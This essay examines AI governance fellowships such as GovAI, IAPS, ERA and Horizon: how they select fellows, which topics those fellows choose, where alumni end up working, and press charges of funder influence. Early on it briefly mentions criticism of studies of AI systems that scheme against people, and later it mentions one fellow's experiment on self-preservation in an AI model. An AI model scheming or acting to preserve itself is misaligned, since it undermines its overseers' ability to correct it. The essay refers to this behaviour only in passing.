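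Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that AI safety researchers often bypass academic journals and conferences, work near their funders and publish on forums whose readers already share many of their assumptions. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to one branch of safety research have reinvented existing methods because they did not engage with the older literature. Other researchers compare studies of AI systems that "scheme" against people with ape-language studies from about 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour.

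Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, and disclosed this in the article. Its editor was still willing to publish a long criticism of the field. This is some evidence that the money does not prevent dissent, though a single article cannot show which criticisms other grantees have kept to themselves.

The researchers in the article have a serious defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Reviewers are often overworked, and some have handed the job to chatbots. Working with people one already knows is also much quicker. A researcher who expects superintelligence within a few years has good reason to care about these delays.

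But the need for speed is a weaker defence of a narrow introductory course, because an organiser can add an outside critic's work to a reading list in an afternoon, without waiting for a journal. BlueDot has done this to some extent, with core readings by Kapoor on open models and by Nora Belrose against a pause.

Most of Transformer's evidence is about technical research, and governance researchers face some checks that technical researchers can avoid. A lawyer may point out that a proposal is illegal, or an official that no agency has the staff to enforce it. But these checks usually come after a newcomer has chosen a subject. An official who explains why a plan to inspect data centres would fail is unlikely to suggest studying wages or policing instead. Newcomers are more likely to get that suggestion in a course or from a supervisor, while they are still deciding what to work on.

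## How fellows are chosen and how they choose a project

GovAI takes about three months to choose its fellows. For the London fellowship starting in January 2027, it closed applications on 12 July 2026 and planned to announce decisions in October. GovAI publishes its selection stages and criteria but not how it scores applicants, so any estimate of how much the canonical questions help an applicant is partly guesswork.

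### From written application to interview

GovAI's selection process starts with a written application. It looks for clear and even-handed work, relevant expertise, a serious interest in a career in AI governance, and good judgement, by which it means the ability to prioritise between research directions and a sense of which ones are feasible. Someone who has read the proposals for verifying an AI treaty can explain which part is unsolved and why three months might be enough to make progress on it. An applicant who wants to study how AI affects hospital staff may have equally good judgement, but probably has to use some of the application to argue that the subject belongs to AI governance.

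Applicants who do well then take an automated test of abstract reasoning that lasts about 20 minutes. Knowledge of AI governance should make no difference to the result, so the test may slightly help people who reason well but have read little in the field. It seems fairly new, since GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* mentions only a written submission, a work test and an interview.

The second round is a paid work test that applicants do remotely. GovAI doesn't publish the task. If it resembles the fellows' work, such as writing a short policy memo, applicants who already know the main papers can spend their time on the argument instead of finding those papers.

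In the last round, GovAI interviews the remaining applicants and checks their references. Contacts may matter as much as knowledge at this point, because someone who has already done a fellowship can name a referee whom GovAI's staff know. Patrick Fitz and Brandon Sayler, who appear in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), had been fellows at ERA the previous summer. Another member of that ERA group, Oskar Galeev, had been a Winter Fellow at GovAI.

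IAPS is more open about valuing knowledge of its subjects. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lists "fluency in the AI topics that IAPS focuses on" as a key part of selection and encourages applicants to read IAPS's research, where they can learn what those topics are. But IAPS puts good judgement first, and an earlier call, in On Think Tanks' *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship*, suggested that a solid understanding of the applicant's own subject could be enough. The 2026 group supports this, as IAPS admitted a Marine Corps pilot and the head of AI at a network of humanitarian organisations, neither of whom mentions a course in AI governance.

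### Pay and the chances of getting in

GovAI has raised its London stipend from £11,000 in its *Summer Fellowship 2025* to £12,000 but is keeping its Washington stipend at $21,000, according to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. Since its 2026 listing, IAPS has raised its stipend from $15,000 to $18,000, and from $22,000 to $24,000 for senior fellows. Fellows who work from its Washington or London office get another $3,000.

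Neither organisation gives an acceptance rate on its fellowship pages. Two programmes that mostly train technical safety researchers have rates that are at least public:

| Programme | Group | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2022 | 33% |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage |
| SPAR | Winter 2026 | About 18%, varying greatly by project |

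The MATS figures are from *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a post by someone at the programme. The SPAR figure is from an applicant's account, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). Governance fellowships attract different people, so these rates are only weak evidence of a GovAI applicant's chances. GovAI has also grown, from 12 seasonal fellows in 2022 to 24 in 2023 and a planned 37 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2023*. IAPS has gone from 12 fellows in 2024 to a maximum of 45 in spring 2027.

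If the odds of admission are close to those at MATS, a cautious applicant has reason to describe interests that the selectors will recognise. There is no direct evidence that applicants do this.

### The match with a supervisor

GovAI's fellows have two weeks to settle on a proposal with their supervisors. Research managers also help decide which project and kind of output would be most valuable. Fellows then have about ten weeks for the research, alongside seminars, skills workshops and meetings where they comment on one another's unfinished work. The result can be a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post, as long as it is for an audience relevant to AI governance.

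Knowing the standard questions probably helps fellows most in those first two weeks. Someone who arrives with a rough idea about chip security can ask the supervisor which version of the question is still open, while someone still learning what export controls are has to catch up and choose a project in the same time.

At IAPS, the supervisor matters even more. IAPS asks fellows about their preferences and looks for a suitable mentor, but the mentor makes the final decision on whether to work with them. Fellows usually join work the mentor is already doing. In each group, IAPS approves only a limited number of independent proposals from fellows with an especially strong idea and the skills to carry it out alone.

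Some mentors' subjects match canonical questions almost word for word. Mauricio Baker, one of four mentors IAPS features from 2026, supervises work on verification, meaning how to check that people are using AI computing power in line with policy, especially for international agreements. The other three work on compute policy, international governance and national security. Someone who already understands verification is an obvious match for Baker.

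Other programmes let applicants see the projects before they apply. FIG's *ai policy* lists the fellowship's project leads and open projects, including ways to measure the economic effects of advanced AI and to help countries coordinate on its risks. SPAR does much the same. An applicant who described SPAR's process applied to five projects and had two interviews, both about the project itself. SPAR rejected the applicant from all five, but the two mentors got in touch to ask what had happened. The rejections turned out to be due to a misunderstanding about the selection process, and the applicant got a place.

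### Whether GovAI has narrowed the choice

GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* and *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* both describe fellows as doing a research project "of their choice". In October 2026, GovAI used "under expert guidance" instead, both for the London winter group and in its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*. These pages alone might suggest that GovAI had begun to choose fellows' topics.

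The application pages don't support that conclusion. In *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, GovAI told applicants for the summer Washington group that they would do a project "of their choice under expert guidance". Its wrap-up for the same group kept only "under expert guidance". GovAI still offers research fellows in London and Washington a free choice of project in 2027. Earlier wrap-ups, such as GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* and *Winter Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up*, contain neither "of their choice" nor "under expert guidance", so the wording has changed before.

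GovAI has made a clearer change to its applied track, which is for fellows who want to do something other than research, such as organising events or managing programmes. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* offered fellows projects of their choice, while its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers projects pitched by GovAI or its partners. But the winter advertisement adds that partners such as the UK's AI Security Institute had already submitted projects for summer 2026. The summer fellows may have chosen from these as well as their own ideas, but the wording of an advertisement is weak evidence of how fellows choose projects in practice.

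GovAI's latest call for the applied track lists Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy among the organisations that have submitted projects. The largest funders of AI safety can therefore propose what a fellow on this track does for three months. As far as GovAI's descriptions show, they have no such role on the research track.

### What fellows worked on

Counting fellows' projects shows how they use their freedom to choose. IAPS published project descriptions for its first group, in 2024, and ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists a project title for each of 30 fellows, a few of whom worked in pairs. Nine of the 30 were on ERA's technical safety track, and the other 21 were in governance or technical governance.

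Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, set seven themes for its first policy fellowship, and the 13 fellows spent six months on projects within them (Mila, 2025). The themes included AI safety as well as equality, climate, Indigenous rights and the role of AI in media and democracy.

The table puts each fellow under one main subject, based on the title or description. The subjects in the first four rows have each had substantial time in at least one version of BlueDot's governance course.

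| Main subject | IAPS, 2024 | ERA, summer 2025 | Mila, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, computing power and export controls | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| International agreements and relations between states | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Dangers of advanced AI, and how to test for or limit them | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| AI laws and government institutions | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Other subjects | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 21 | 13 |

At IAPS and ERA together, 29 of the 33 fellows (88%) worked on one of the first four subjects, compared with three of 13 at Mila.

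The rows are broad, which makes the fellows look more alike than they were. The third row includes both Antonia Juelich's study of how terrorist groups use AI and May Dixit's experiment on self-preservation in an AI model. Some projects could also be classified differently. Tereza Zoumpalova of IAPS consulted civil society groups before the Paris AI summit. The table lists this as international work, but someone interested in public participation might call it an exception. Reclassifying a few such projects would not close the gap with Mila.

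All four clear exceptions were at ERA. Eugene Kim built a test for whether AI systems break the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. Jacob Schaal worked on an index of which jobs AI could automate. Bart Kubiak examined whether AI agents could be legal persons, and Chris Leong argued for AI advisers that give wise advice. BlueDot's course had no unit on discrimination or labour, the subjects of Kim's and Schaal's projects, so ERA evidently did not require its fellows to stay within the usual reading list.

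Mila's projects differ even more from ERA's. Adio-Adet Dinika proposed safety rules based on the experience of workers who label data for AI systems and do similar jobs. Others studied AI in international courts, recovering minerals from mine waste, and using AI data in humanitarian decisions in Eastern Africa. Mila chose the themes and presumably attracted people who liked them, so its fellows were not freer than ERA's. But the comparison shows that policy fellows choose very different questions when their host has different interests.

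GovAI, the largest of these programmes, is missing from the table because its wrap-ups present the projects as images. A biography at IAPS describes one GovAI project from winter 2026, in which Calvin Duff, a British diplomat, studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. IAPS also describes two projects from its own 2026 group. Severin Field contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI, and Yvette Bourcicot helped implement state AI safety laws and brought officials and experts together to develop verification tools. All three projects would fit the table's first four rows, but IAPS chose its two for an advertisement, so they may not be typical.

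The other biographies in IAPS's 2026 group are more varied than those examples. Ethan Chiu has studied the migrant workers who sustain the chip industry, Michael Endrias focuses partly on privacy law, and Tom Steer is interested in inclusive economic development. If their final projects are about export controls and treaties, that will be better evidence of an effect than anything in the table.

### Why free choices can converge

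Supervisors are the best-documented influence on which projects fellows choose. IAPS says it usually places fellows within a supervisor's existing work, so its choice of mentors largely determines their topics. For GovAI, this influence is an inference from the expertise of its staff and network, which covers risk management, regulation, US-China relations, AI economics and several other fields. A fellow who wants to study wages could find good advice there, but one who wants to study how police use facial recognition might not.

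Senior colleagues' publications give a similar impression. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* lists 37 papers from January 2023 to March 2024. At least eight are about computing power or hardware and five are about economics, but none has discrimination or policing in its title. The list doesn't separate fellows' papers from staff papers, so it describes the research around fellows better than the fellows' own choices. Supervisors may also have come through the same programmes. Christopher Byrd, listed in ERA's *2023 Mentors*, had done research at GovAI and was interested in export controls and compute governance.

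A programme can work against this. MATS considers the diversity of research when it selects mentors, and it expected to accept 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026. Programmes can also let fellows work without a mentor, but they are wary of doing so. *Retrospective*, an account of the 2023 PIBBSS safety fellowship, reports that a handful of the 18 fellows worked this way and that the organisers set a fairly high standard for allowing it.

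Fellowships are also short. Ten weeks is enough to compare a proposed AI treaty with nuclear inspections, because the treaty proposals and the inspection rules already exist. It is probably not enough to get a hospital's permission, collect data on its patients and find out whether an algorithm treats some of them worse. More than half of IAPS's last group extended their fellowships, by four to 12 weeks, so three months is often not enough even for work that is already under way. The lack of time may lead fellows to prefer questions somebody has already defined, but this is an inference, and Kim's housing test shows that a short project can also be on a less familiar subject.

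Fellows who want a defined question can find one in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) or the collections of project ideas that BlueDot has assigned. Both papers have connections to the programmes. *Open Problems* received early comments at a meeting that GovAI hosted, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites a paper on adapting society to advanced AI by a group that included Jamie Bernardi and Lennart Heim, who had both been GovAI fellows. There is no record of how many fellows take a topic from such a list. Some may use the lists to see which topics many people are already working on.

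The project also has to help the fellow find work. GovAI encourages fellows to discuss their next job with its staff and network, who will know most about jobs in AI governance. For fellows in IAPS's 2024 group, the project sometimes led directly to a job. Zoumpalova, Amin Oueslati and Jonathan Schmidt did their projects with The Future Society, a think tank, and all three then joined it. A fellow who sees this has a good reason to choose a subject that a likely employer is already working on, though these three may have chosen theirs for other reasons.

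A selection effect could produce much the same table even if all of these pressures were weak. Christina Krawec, who had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, studied how its methods could help to verify AI agreements. Aytunç İlhan wrote about the governance of AI chips after a career in defence and semiconductors. ERA also now announces its interests in advance. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* (Reuben, 2026) describes its winter fellowship as focused on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, so people who prefer other subjects may never apply.

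### One project from start to publication

Sumaya Nur Adan's work shows how an earlier interest can fit a subject the host cares about. In October 2023, according to its list of posts, GovAI published her argument that developed countries should not underestimate the value of including the Global South in international talks on AI governance. Before the IAPS fellowship, she had also studied how global institutions could share the benefits of AI fairly while reducing its risks, and had contributed to projects with the African Commission.

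Adan's 2024 project at IAPS covered the goals, format and challenges of the international network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The subject was narrower and more practical than that of the 2023 post, but the same concern could easily carry over, since any such network has to decide which countries belong and what countries outside it can learn from it.

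Adan then wrote a commentary with IAPS on the network. She also planned to keep working with IAPS on a way for governments to share knowledge about AI safety policy, a project that the International Telecommunication Union had commissioned. She later co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access, whose name combines the two interests.

IAPS does not say who suggested the network as a topic. It may have been Adan, or a supervisor who saw that it suited her. She had written about who takes part in AI governance before the fellowship began, so IAPS can't have given her that question. But it may well have given her a version that was easier to finish and publish in a few months.

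Tao Burga, from the same group, seems to have moved further. As an undergraduate, Burga investigated the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. At IAPS, Burga studied mechanisms built into chips and what compute governance could learn from nuclear weapons. Burga co-wrote a paper with the Center for a New American Security on what those mechanisms could be worth to American chip companies, then planned another project with the think tank on international compute governance.

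## Where alumni went to work

BlueDot Impact has published one fairly detailed study of what its students did next, *2022 AI alignment course impact*, but it covers the technical course rather than the governance course. The Horizon Institute for Public Service gives a single percentage in a call for applicants, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. ERA lists some of its alumni by name. Founders Pledge, an outside organisation, interviewed several fellows before recommending Horizon to donors.

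| Programme | People covered | Result | What counted as success | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 alignment course | 342 people offered a place | 123 people, or 36% | Working roughly full-time on AI safety in early 2024 | Online searches, plus a survey with no stated response rate |
| ERA, all years | More than 200 fellows | 27 names, no rate | Working to reduce risks from frontier AI | ERA's own choice of examples |
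| Horizon, by its own count | Alumni up to 2025 | More than 90% | A full-time job in policy or government | Not stated |
| Horizon, by Founders Pledge | Fellows who had finished, from more than 50 placed | 100% | Staying in policy or public service | Not stated, apart from the interviews |

None of these results has a comparison group. The best-known programmes have not published any follow-up of the applicants they rejected, although they know who those people are.

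### BlueDot's count of its 2022 students

BlueDot's application form asked for a CV, experience in AI safety and career plans. BlueDot estimated from the answers that 18 of the 342 people it accepted were already working on AI safety. Two years later, staff searched for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts, and sent a survey. They concluded that 123 of the 342 were working in the field by then.

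Searching for all the alumni was a good decision, because those who have lost interest are less likely to answer a survey. But the people who ran the course also judged whose work counted as motivated by AI safety.

BlueDot then checked the original applications of the 105. When they applied, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot says the course helped them find good jobs sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

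The apparent cost depends heavily on which of these numbers is used. At about £440 per student, the course cost roughly £150,000, or about £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field and £7,500 for each of the 20. A funder might consider £7,500 good value for a whole career. The 20 is also an estimate, since some people with no plans in January 2022 would have become interested after ChatGPT appeared that November, with or without a course.

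BlueDot could have tested this with little effort by searching online, in the same way, for the 108 of its 450 applicants who received no offer. The fairest comparison would be with those who only just missed a place.

BlueDot's later figures are less informative. It has advertised that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such a role or saying how many graduates the percentage is based on. On a job board, BlueDot says it has trained over 7,000 people and that hundreds of them work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. "Hundreds" out of 7,000 could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and the 7,000 include people who studied biosecurity.

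BlueDot Impact lists 25 employers of alumni from its governance course, including the European Commission, NATO and the United Nations. It does not say how many alumni work at each, so some may employ only one.

BlueDot Impact also offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to work in the field. A graduate counted as working full-time on AI safety may therefore be living on a BlueDot grant. A useful placement figure would separate these graduates from those hired by other organisations.

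### What the fellowships report

The 27 fellows ERA names are at most about 13% of its total. ERA chose them because they work on risks from frontier AI, so the list can't show how many fellows left the field. Of the 27, four went to GovAI, three to the UK's AI Security Institute, and two each to the RAND Corporation and the Institute for Law & AI. The list is partly out of date, because ERA places Claire Dennis under GovAI but reports elsewhere on the same page that she has moved to Microsoft.

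ERA also publishes 12 short accounts by fellows. A 2023 fellow thought it "highly likely" that they would not have their current job without the fellowship. Others wrote that it sped up their careers, a smaller claim that is probably easier for a fellow to judge.

GovAI points to organisations its alumni have founded when it advertises its programmes. Trajectory Labs builds safety tests and training environments for AI companies, and the Safe AI Forum convenes international dialogues on AI safety. GovAI now wants more such organisations, and offers a one-year salaried position to people who want to start one, with $150,000 in seed money from partner funders.

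Horizon's percentages are the highest, but Horizon selects fellows for the outcome it measures. Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the fellowship has to choose people who are willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. It would be surprising if most of them left for industry. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, though Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

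Horizon may still have made a large difference to these people, for example by helping a scientist who had long wanted to work in Congress get a job there. In that case, it would have had little effect on which questions the scientist cares about.

Outsiders have begun to collect better data, mostly on technical fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* presents a dataset of more than 600 alumni and suggests using it to measure how many stay in the field after one, two or three years. It leaves open what share would have entered AI safety without a fellowship, a figure its author calls "the Golden Egg". *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. It acknowledges that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and that their views on how much MATS helped them are subjective.

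### Open Philanthropy's surveys

Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were already doing work it valued, or seemed likely to do so, about what had led them there. According to Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, it ran the first survey from September to November 2020 to help it decide what to fund.

The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people they expected to have especially valuable careers, preferably people who had become promising since mid-2017. Some advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about. Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) replied. Each received $200 for a questionnaire that probably took around three hours. Staff and advisers gave every respondent a numerical weight, based on how much good they expected that person's career to do, and used the weights in much of the analysis.

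Respondents gave organisations 60–70% of the credit, books and other writing 20–30%, and local groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. On another measure that included conversations with specific people, these received about 30%. The student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received roughly half the credit given to all effective altruism groups. Rose thought most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, before the large governance course existed, so the survey can't show whether that course worked.

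The more relevant 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and policy organisations and some promising early-career people. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 60% of them named a programme or organisation supported by the funder's capacity-building team as one of the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents wrote their answers without a list to choose from. Asya works on that team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

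| Influence named in 2023 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Only five people named BlueDot's online course series, and no governance fellowship is among the commonly named influences. But the survey may undercount courses. Adam, one of the people Asya profiles, joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group that students ran at Harvard. Someone like him could easily write "university group" and mean the course, the friends they made there or both. The survey would also miss a course that someone ranked fifth, because respondents could name only four influences.

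The survey's design is more likely to overstate the programmes' influence than to understate it. Suppose two students take the same course in 2022. One wins a fellowship and joins a think tank, while the other finds the readings implausible and becomes a tax lawyer. An adviser asked to recommend promising people will think of the first student and has probably never heard of the second. The funder then learns about the career the course may have helped, but not about the student it put off or failed to influence. Rose acknowledged this problem, describing the 2020 results as mainly data about success stories.

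Successful students may also have been heading for the field already. A former GovAI fellow quoted by Asya called the fellowship very important, but thought they would probably have found their way into AI governance anyway. The fellowship made them useful much faster. In a survey of influences, this person could give the same answer as someone the fellowship had recruited from an unrelated career.

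The 60% therefore means that most people whom the funder considered promising remembered something it had paid for as important, not that the funder caused 60% of these careers. That is still useful to know, since a programme that nobody remembered would be a poor use of money. Asya also combined the survey with individual stories, in which people describe conversations and invitations that changed their plans. Those stories are good evidence that programmes can redirect a career, but not of how often they do.

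### Alumni who return as teachers and selectors

A programme that recruits few new people could still influence what they study if its alumni teach the next group. Alumni can return most quickly as facilitators. In 2022 BlueDot struggled to find enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people in its network. It later hired Teaching Fellows, who each lead five to ten courses after passing a mock discussion, and it invites graduates of the governance course to look at openings. At about eight people per group, one Teaching Fellow could lead discussions for 40 to 80 newcomers.

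Ryan Kidd quickly went from student to co-lead of MATS. By Asya's account, he became concerned about AI through effective altruism around 2020, while doing a physics PhD and helping run a student group in Queensland. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, failed to get into two research organisations and joined the pilot of MATS. During the programme he sent one of its organisers a document on how he would improve it. The organisers invited him to join them, and he has co-led MATS since late 2022.

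Someone who moves from participant to organiser in two years may know the programme's weaknesses very well but have had little exposure to questions outside it. A university lecturer usually waits much longer between their first reading list and their first chance to choose students, which is frustrating but gives them time to meet other ideas. Kidd's example is from technical safety, but governance programmes are also young and short of experienced staff.

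Catherine Brewer moved from the fellowships to the funder. Asya describes a Catherine, evidently Brewer, who found 80,000 Hours before university, helped run events for Oxford's effective altruism group and became interested in AI safety by arguing with friends there. Someone from the group suggested ERA's fellowship. Brewer then did GovAI's, which was even more helpful, and applied to Open Philanthropy. ERA now lists Brewer at Coefficient Giving.

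Coefficient submits projects for GovAI's applied track, so a former fellow who works there could help decide what later fellows do. Brewer's job may not involve this. But the former GovAI fellow who expected to enter the field anyway went on to make grants, and funded several projects partly because they would train or recruit people.

Alumni can also pass on questions through the organisations they found. The Safe AI Forum, one such organisation, has submitted projects for the applied track. GovAI expects its research fellows to mentor people at the start of their careers. Lennart Heim, a former GovAI fellow, wrote the introduction to compute governance that BlueDot's students read in 2023.

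Claire Dennis's case is less clear-cut because international institutions were already part of her work before her ERA fellowship, which probably gave her a new way to apply that interest. She had studied climate change and AI policy at Princeton and represented the university at a UN climate summit. At ERA in 2023, she co-wrote a report on what the UN could do about the most capable AI models, then a paper on international frameworks for governing AI. She later worked on the International Report on AI Safety at GovAI before joining Microsoft.

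These careers show that alumni reach positions where they could pass on what they learned, but not that they pass on the same questions. People who know a syllabus well often tire of it before others do, and Kidd got his job partly by criticising the programme.

### Politico's charge against Horizon

Horizon has drawn the most public argument about where alumni work. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) summarised the charge that a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was covertly influencing Washington. The fellows belonged to a network that wanted policymakers to focus on long-term risks, which critics feared would be a distraction.

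Open Philanthropy paid for the first group of fellows. Its grant records now list some of the places where they worked, so the arrangement is hard to call secret, but people who met a fellow in a Senate office may not have known who paid the salary. The salaries alone are not enough evidence for the claim about influence, and Fortune's summary includes no example of an office that changed its agenda because of a fellow.

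Zwetsloot answered the main criticisms in The Chronicle of Philanthropy six weeks later. He said that he had run the project independently from the beginning, and that Open Philanthropy had housed it only because he had no nonprofit of his own. He gave examples of work that fellows and their hosts had chosen, including checking AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. Another fellow had helped run the government's free COVID test and mask programme.

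Zwetsloot naturally chose examples that suited his argument, but they show that some fellows worked on problems other than catastrophic AI risk. Checking AI tools for fairness addresses the kind of present-day problem that critics thought the network neglected. His account is consistent with Open Philanthropy's general assurance that it leaves its grantees free.

A fellow can still influence an office without instructions from a donor. The first fellows were recruited partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects. If a senator asked one of them for a short memo on the dangers of AI, the fellow might know experts on catastrophe but nobody who studies hiring software. This makes the critics' concern plausible, but it doesn't show that any memo changed a senator's mind.

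Critics also suspected that the fellows would favour AI companies. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, Zwetsloot had worked there as a contractor, and some fellows came directly from large AI companies. Zwetsloot replied that former employees are sometimes among a company's harshest critics.

### The export-control charge and what followed

In autumn 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made a related charge about export controls. Many effective altruists support restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and the newspaper found three connections between Horizon's fellows and that policy:

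- A fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls", according to Horizon's own profile of her.
- A fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security had researched whether export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology.
- Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying top chips. While the fellow was there, his office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China.

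The first two are solid evidence of what fellows worked on, and both fellows received offers to stay in government. The evidence of influence is weaker, because a technical adviser at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would probably have studied those controls whoever paid the salary.

The connection to Banks would matter most if the fellow had shaped the bill, which senators later added to their version of the annual defence bill. The Washington Examiner asked his office about this and got no reply. It also noted that national security hawks favour export controls for their own reasons, so a Republican senator could have supported them without a Horizon fellow's suggestion.

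Neither charge comes with proof that a fellow changed an office's agenda. That doesn't rule it out, because congressional staff do much of their work in private and an office has little reason to publicly credit an adviser whom someone else pays. Better evidence would be an early draft of a bill, an account from a colleague, or a comparison between offices that hosted fellows and similar offices that did not.

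Horizon repeated to the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that hosts direct the fellows' work. It also said its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and it says it does not screen applicants for ideology. The newspaper counted nine fellows who had worked in Republican congressional offices and six who had worked in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

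Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, because this is a conflict of interest even without proof of influence. Horizon's reply only partly answers this, since a donor with a strong view on chips can benefit when a host decides to work on them. But Stretton also described the fellows as staff whom the AI industry was inserting into Congress, which does not fit well with the accusation that they helped to restrict chip sales.

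Horizon could weaken the objection by relying less on one family's money. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one of several funders, and Horizon had found others, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. But that year Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

Horizon kept growing in 2026. It described a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni when it recruited its 2026 group, and more than 100 a year later, in a call reproduced by Binghamton University. It also ran a policy workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation. Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), a notice for students, says many past participants had gone on to the Horizon Fellowship or to the foundation's fellowship for conservatives. This makes it harder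 to treat Horizon as one political camp's project, although conservatives can share Open Philanthropy's concern about catastrophic risks.

The press has covered other programmes with similar donors. The Washington Examiner's stories tagged *effective altruism* include a November 2025 investigation of a media fellowship funded by technology donors and a May 2026 article on the origins of Humans First, a campaign about AI.

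Congress has also begun, very slowly, to hire its own AI specialists. Irwin (2026) reports in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI in the Congress that begins in January 2027, and Irwin expects other members to follow. Zwetsloot had already said in 2023 that fellowships were too small to be a long-term solution and that government needed its own experts.

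The shortage helps both sides of the argument about Horizon. It supports the claim that offices need technical advisers, but it also means that an outside fellow may give advice that no one else in the office knows enough to challenge.

Moran's case also shows how easily a reporter could give a fellow too much credit. Before hiring anyone, he had introduced a bill that would make AI companies report security breaches. He had also co-sponsored a bill that would require them to be able to shut their models down, and three bills on export controls. If his new fellow spends next year on export controls, the timing will look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know that Moran already supported them before the fellow arrived.

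## Whether early training lasts

A former fellow who still studies compute governance five years after the fellowship may do so because of the training, an earlier interest or the jobs available. To credit the training, a researcher has to estimate what the fellow would have done without it.

### What the gap between alumni and others contains

Suppose someone compares a programme's alumni with people who never applied, and counts how many in each group work on canonical questions. The difference between the groups has two parts:

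observed gap = programme's effect + selection effect

Statisticians write this more exactly. Let Y₁ equal 1 if a person would work on a canonical question after attending the programme, and 0 if not. Let Y₀ describe the same person without the programme, and let D equal 1 for people who attended and 0 for people who did not. With E for an average,

E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1] + (E[Y₀ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0])

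The left side is the observable gap. The first term on the right is the programme's effect on the people who attended. The part in brackets is the selection effect, the difference that would have existed if the programme had never run. The equation is always true, but separating the two terms on the right requires knowing E[Y₀ | D = 1], the share of alumni who would have worked on canonical questions without the programme, which nobody can observe directly.

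The numbers in this table are invented:

| | One year later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni working on canonical questions | 70% | 60% |
| The same people, had they not attended | 40% | 48% |
| People who never applied | 5% | 10% |
| Observed gap | 65 points | 50 points |
| Programme's effect | 30 points | 12 points |
| Selection effect | 35 points | 38 points |

After five years, selection accounts for 38 of the gap's 50 points, or 76%. The programme's effect has fallen by more than half, because some alumni have left the field and others would have entered it by then without the programme. The former GovAI fellow who expected to reach AI governance anyway, only later, is an example of the second group. But the gap has shrunk by less than a quarter, so someone who saw only the gap would conclude that the training had lasted well.

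The 12-point effect is also a net figure. The programme could have drawn 15 people in every 100 towards canonical questions and put off three, like the member of the Oxford reading group who decided against a career in the field.

### A free economics course for judges

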